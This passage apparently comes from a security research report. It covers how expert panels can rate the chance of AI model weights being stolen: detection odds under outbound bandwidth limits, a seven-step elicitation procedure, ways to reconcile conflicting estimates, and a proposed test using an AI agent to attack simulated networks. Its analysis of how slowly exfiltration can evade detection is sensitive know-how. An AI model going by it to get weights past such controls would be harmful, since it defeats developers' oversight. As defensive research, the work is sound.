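Suppose the smallest usable copy is 1,000 gigabytes and the limit is 10 gigabytes a day. The theft then takes at least 100 days. If the defenders have a 2 percent chance of noticing it each day, the thief has a 13 percent chance of going undetected for 100 days (0.98¹⁰⁰). If a 200-gigabyte copy is enough, the theft could take only 20 days, and that chance rises to 67 percent. The panel can debate the copy's size and the daily chance of detection instead of guessing one probability for the whole stage.

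It also has to consider whether the limit will hold. Suppose the experts see a 5 percent chance that the limit fails, and a 60 percent chance of exfiltration if it does. For the 1,000-gigabyte copy, the estimate for the stage is then

0.95 × 0.13 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.16, or 16 percent.

This estimate is also a ceiling for the whole route, even if nobody knows how easily the attacker can get in.

That ceiling is especially useful for the most capable states. No one can measure how many unknown software flaws a state has collected, so the panel can only record a wide range for initial access, and spending more hours on the question may not narrow it.

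Published plans differ in how far they rely on outbound limits. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's limits as preliminary. Anthropic expected them to eventually become low enough to make stealing the weights before detection very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. It did not design these protections to stop state attackers who target the company. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining limits with other measures, such as letting a message out only in reply to a request.

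The draft by Thiergart and colleagues relies more heavily on its physical limit and requires exfiltration tests, whose results a panel could use as evidence. But the draft assumes that the weights are much larger than the data that has to leave, and calls for other controls if they are not. It also specifies encrypted physical media for larger transfers. Stealing such a drive and its decryption key would be a separate route, and a panel could not use the network limit to judge that route's chance of success.

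### A procedure for rating one route

A panel could combine the two methods in seven steps.

1. Fix the question. Name the route, the target and its defenses, the attacker class, the time available and what counts as success. Assume that the attacker makes one attempt, and estimate separately whether the attacker will try.
2. Ask each expert privately for the route's overall chance of success and the main reasons for it.
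3. Ask each expert privately for the chance of success at each stage, given success at every earlier stage. Provide any measurements, such as the outbound limit.
4. Multiply each expert's own stage estimates.
5. Show each expert the gap between the two answers, and show the panel how much its members differ at each stage.
6. Discuss the largest gaps, looking for missing routes and for estimates that ignore earlier successes. Then let the experts revise both answers in private.
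7. Publish the revised holistic ratings, the products and the stage estimates, with the range of answers for each.

Whichever of steps 2 and 3 comes first can influence the answer to the other. An expert who has already given an overall rating of 30 percent may choose stage estimates that multiply to about 30 percent, which would hide the gap between the two methods. An expert who starts with the stages may repeat their product as the overall rating. The panel can have half its members start with the overall rating and half with the stages, then check whether the order made a difference.

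In step 4, the panel should multiply each expert's stage probabilities before averaging across experts. Suppose one expert gives both stages of a short route 90 percent and another gives both 30 percent. Their products are 81 and 9 percent, which average to 45 percent. Averaging the stages first gives 60 percent for each and a product of 36 percent, because it ignores that one expert rates the attacker higher at both stages.

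### When one expert says 30 percent and 11 percent

Suppose an expert gives a route a 30 percent chance overall and rates its four stages at 80, 70, 50 and 40 percent, which multiply to 11 percent. The route scores 2 on RAND's scale using the overall estimate and 1 using the product of the stages. If this were the deciding score, the difference would determine whether a defense belongs at this security level.

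The panel can work out what would make the two answers agree. Changing the exfiltration estimate alone would not be enough, because even certain success at that stage would raise the product only to 28 percent. The expert would have to raise the estimates for at least two stages. Alternatively, the 30 percent estimate may include another way to steal the weights. An independent second route would need a 21 percent chance of success to bring the total to 30 percent, and the panel can ask whether the expert had such a route in mind.

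| What the discussion reveals | Revision | Chance for this route |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 percent included theft by an insider | Rate the insider route separately | 11% |
| The late stages were rated for an average intruder, without assuming earlier success | Raise reaching storage and exfiltration to 60% each | 20% |
| The expert did not know about the outbound limit | Lower exfiltration to 16% | 4.5% |

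These explanations lead to very different ratings, and no formula applied to 30 and 11 could choose among them.

If the expert can't explain the gap, the panel may still need one number. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, a study of how to resolve such conflicts, compares the mind to a measuring instrument, such as a ruler or a balance. On that view, the two answers are two imperfect readings of the same quantity, and the panel can average them. One way is to take the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

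√(0.30/0.70 × 0.11/0.89) = 0.23, which is a probability of 19 percent.

Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives a consistent result whether the panel rates success or failure. Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities instead gives 18 percent for success and 79 percent for failure, which do not add up to 100.

A panel should use this average only as a fallback. It gives both answers equal weight, although the panel may have no reason to trust them equally. If the 30 percent covers two routes and the 11 percent only one, the average is not a valid estimate for either the one route or the two together. The choice of average can also decide the score. This average is 19 percent, which is rated 1, but the ordinary average of the same two answers is 20.5 percent, which is rated 2. A panel that has to use an average should publish both original answers with it and mark the rating as unresolved.

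### An experiment that could compare the methods

Researchers could test the methods on simulated networks, where they can measure how often an attack succeeds. They could build eight networks and test each one with five different sets of defenses, for 40 cases. An AI agent would attack each case 100 times. If its true success rate in a case were 20 percent, the measured rate would typically be within about four percentage points of that.

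Constantin reported that computing for GPT-6.2 Astra typically cost $168 per attempt on AISI's Zero Energy range. At that rate, 4,000 attempts would cost $672,000. Smaller networks would be cheaper to attack and quicker to build.

The researchers would then assign 120 security experts at random to three groups of 40. Each expert would rate ten cases, with 20 minutes per case, so no group could do better just by spending longer.

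| Group | Task |
|---|---|
| Holistic | Write down reasons, then give one overall rating |
| Stages only | Give conditional stage estimates, which the researchers multiply |
| Stages first | Give conditional stage estimates, then an overall rating |

Each rating's score would be the squared difference between the rating and the measured success rate. Comparing the overall ratings of the first and third groups would show whether thinking about stages improves judgment. Within the third group, the researchers could compare each expert's final rating with the product of that expert's stage estimates to see whether the expert or the formula combines the estimates better.

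Some cases should differ in the number of stages but not in the difficulty of the hardest stage, to test whether experts neglect the length of an attack. Others should include a route that the briefing does not mention, since a test that lists every route would favor multiplication. The researchers could also use the milestone method to find out which stage estimates were wrong. All the experts should see the results of a few practice cases first, because most of them will not know what the agent can do.

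The number of cases limits what the experiment can show more than the number of experts does, as it did in Gomez and colleagues' study of three events. The 40 cases here share eight networks, so they are not fully independent. The researchers should check that a method does better on most of the networks. An AI agent in a simulated network cannot bribe an employee or wait years for an opportunity, so a good result for multiplication would support using it for network attacks by similar agents more than for a state's long campaign against a developer.
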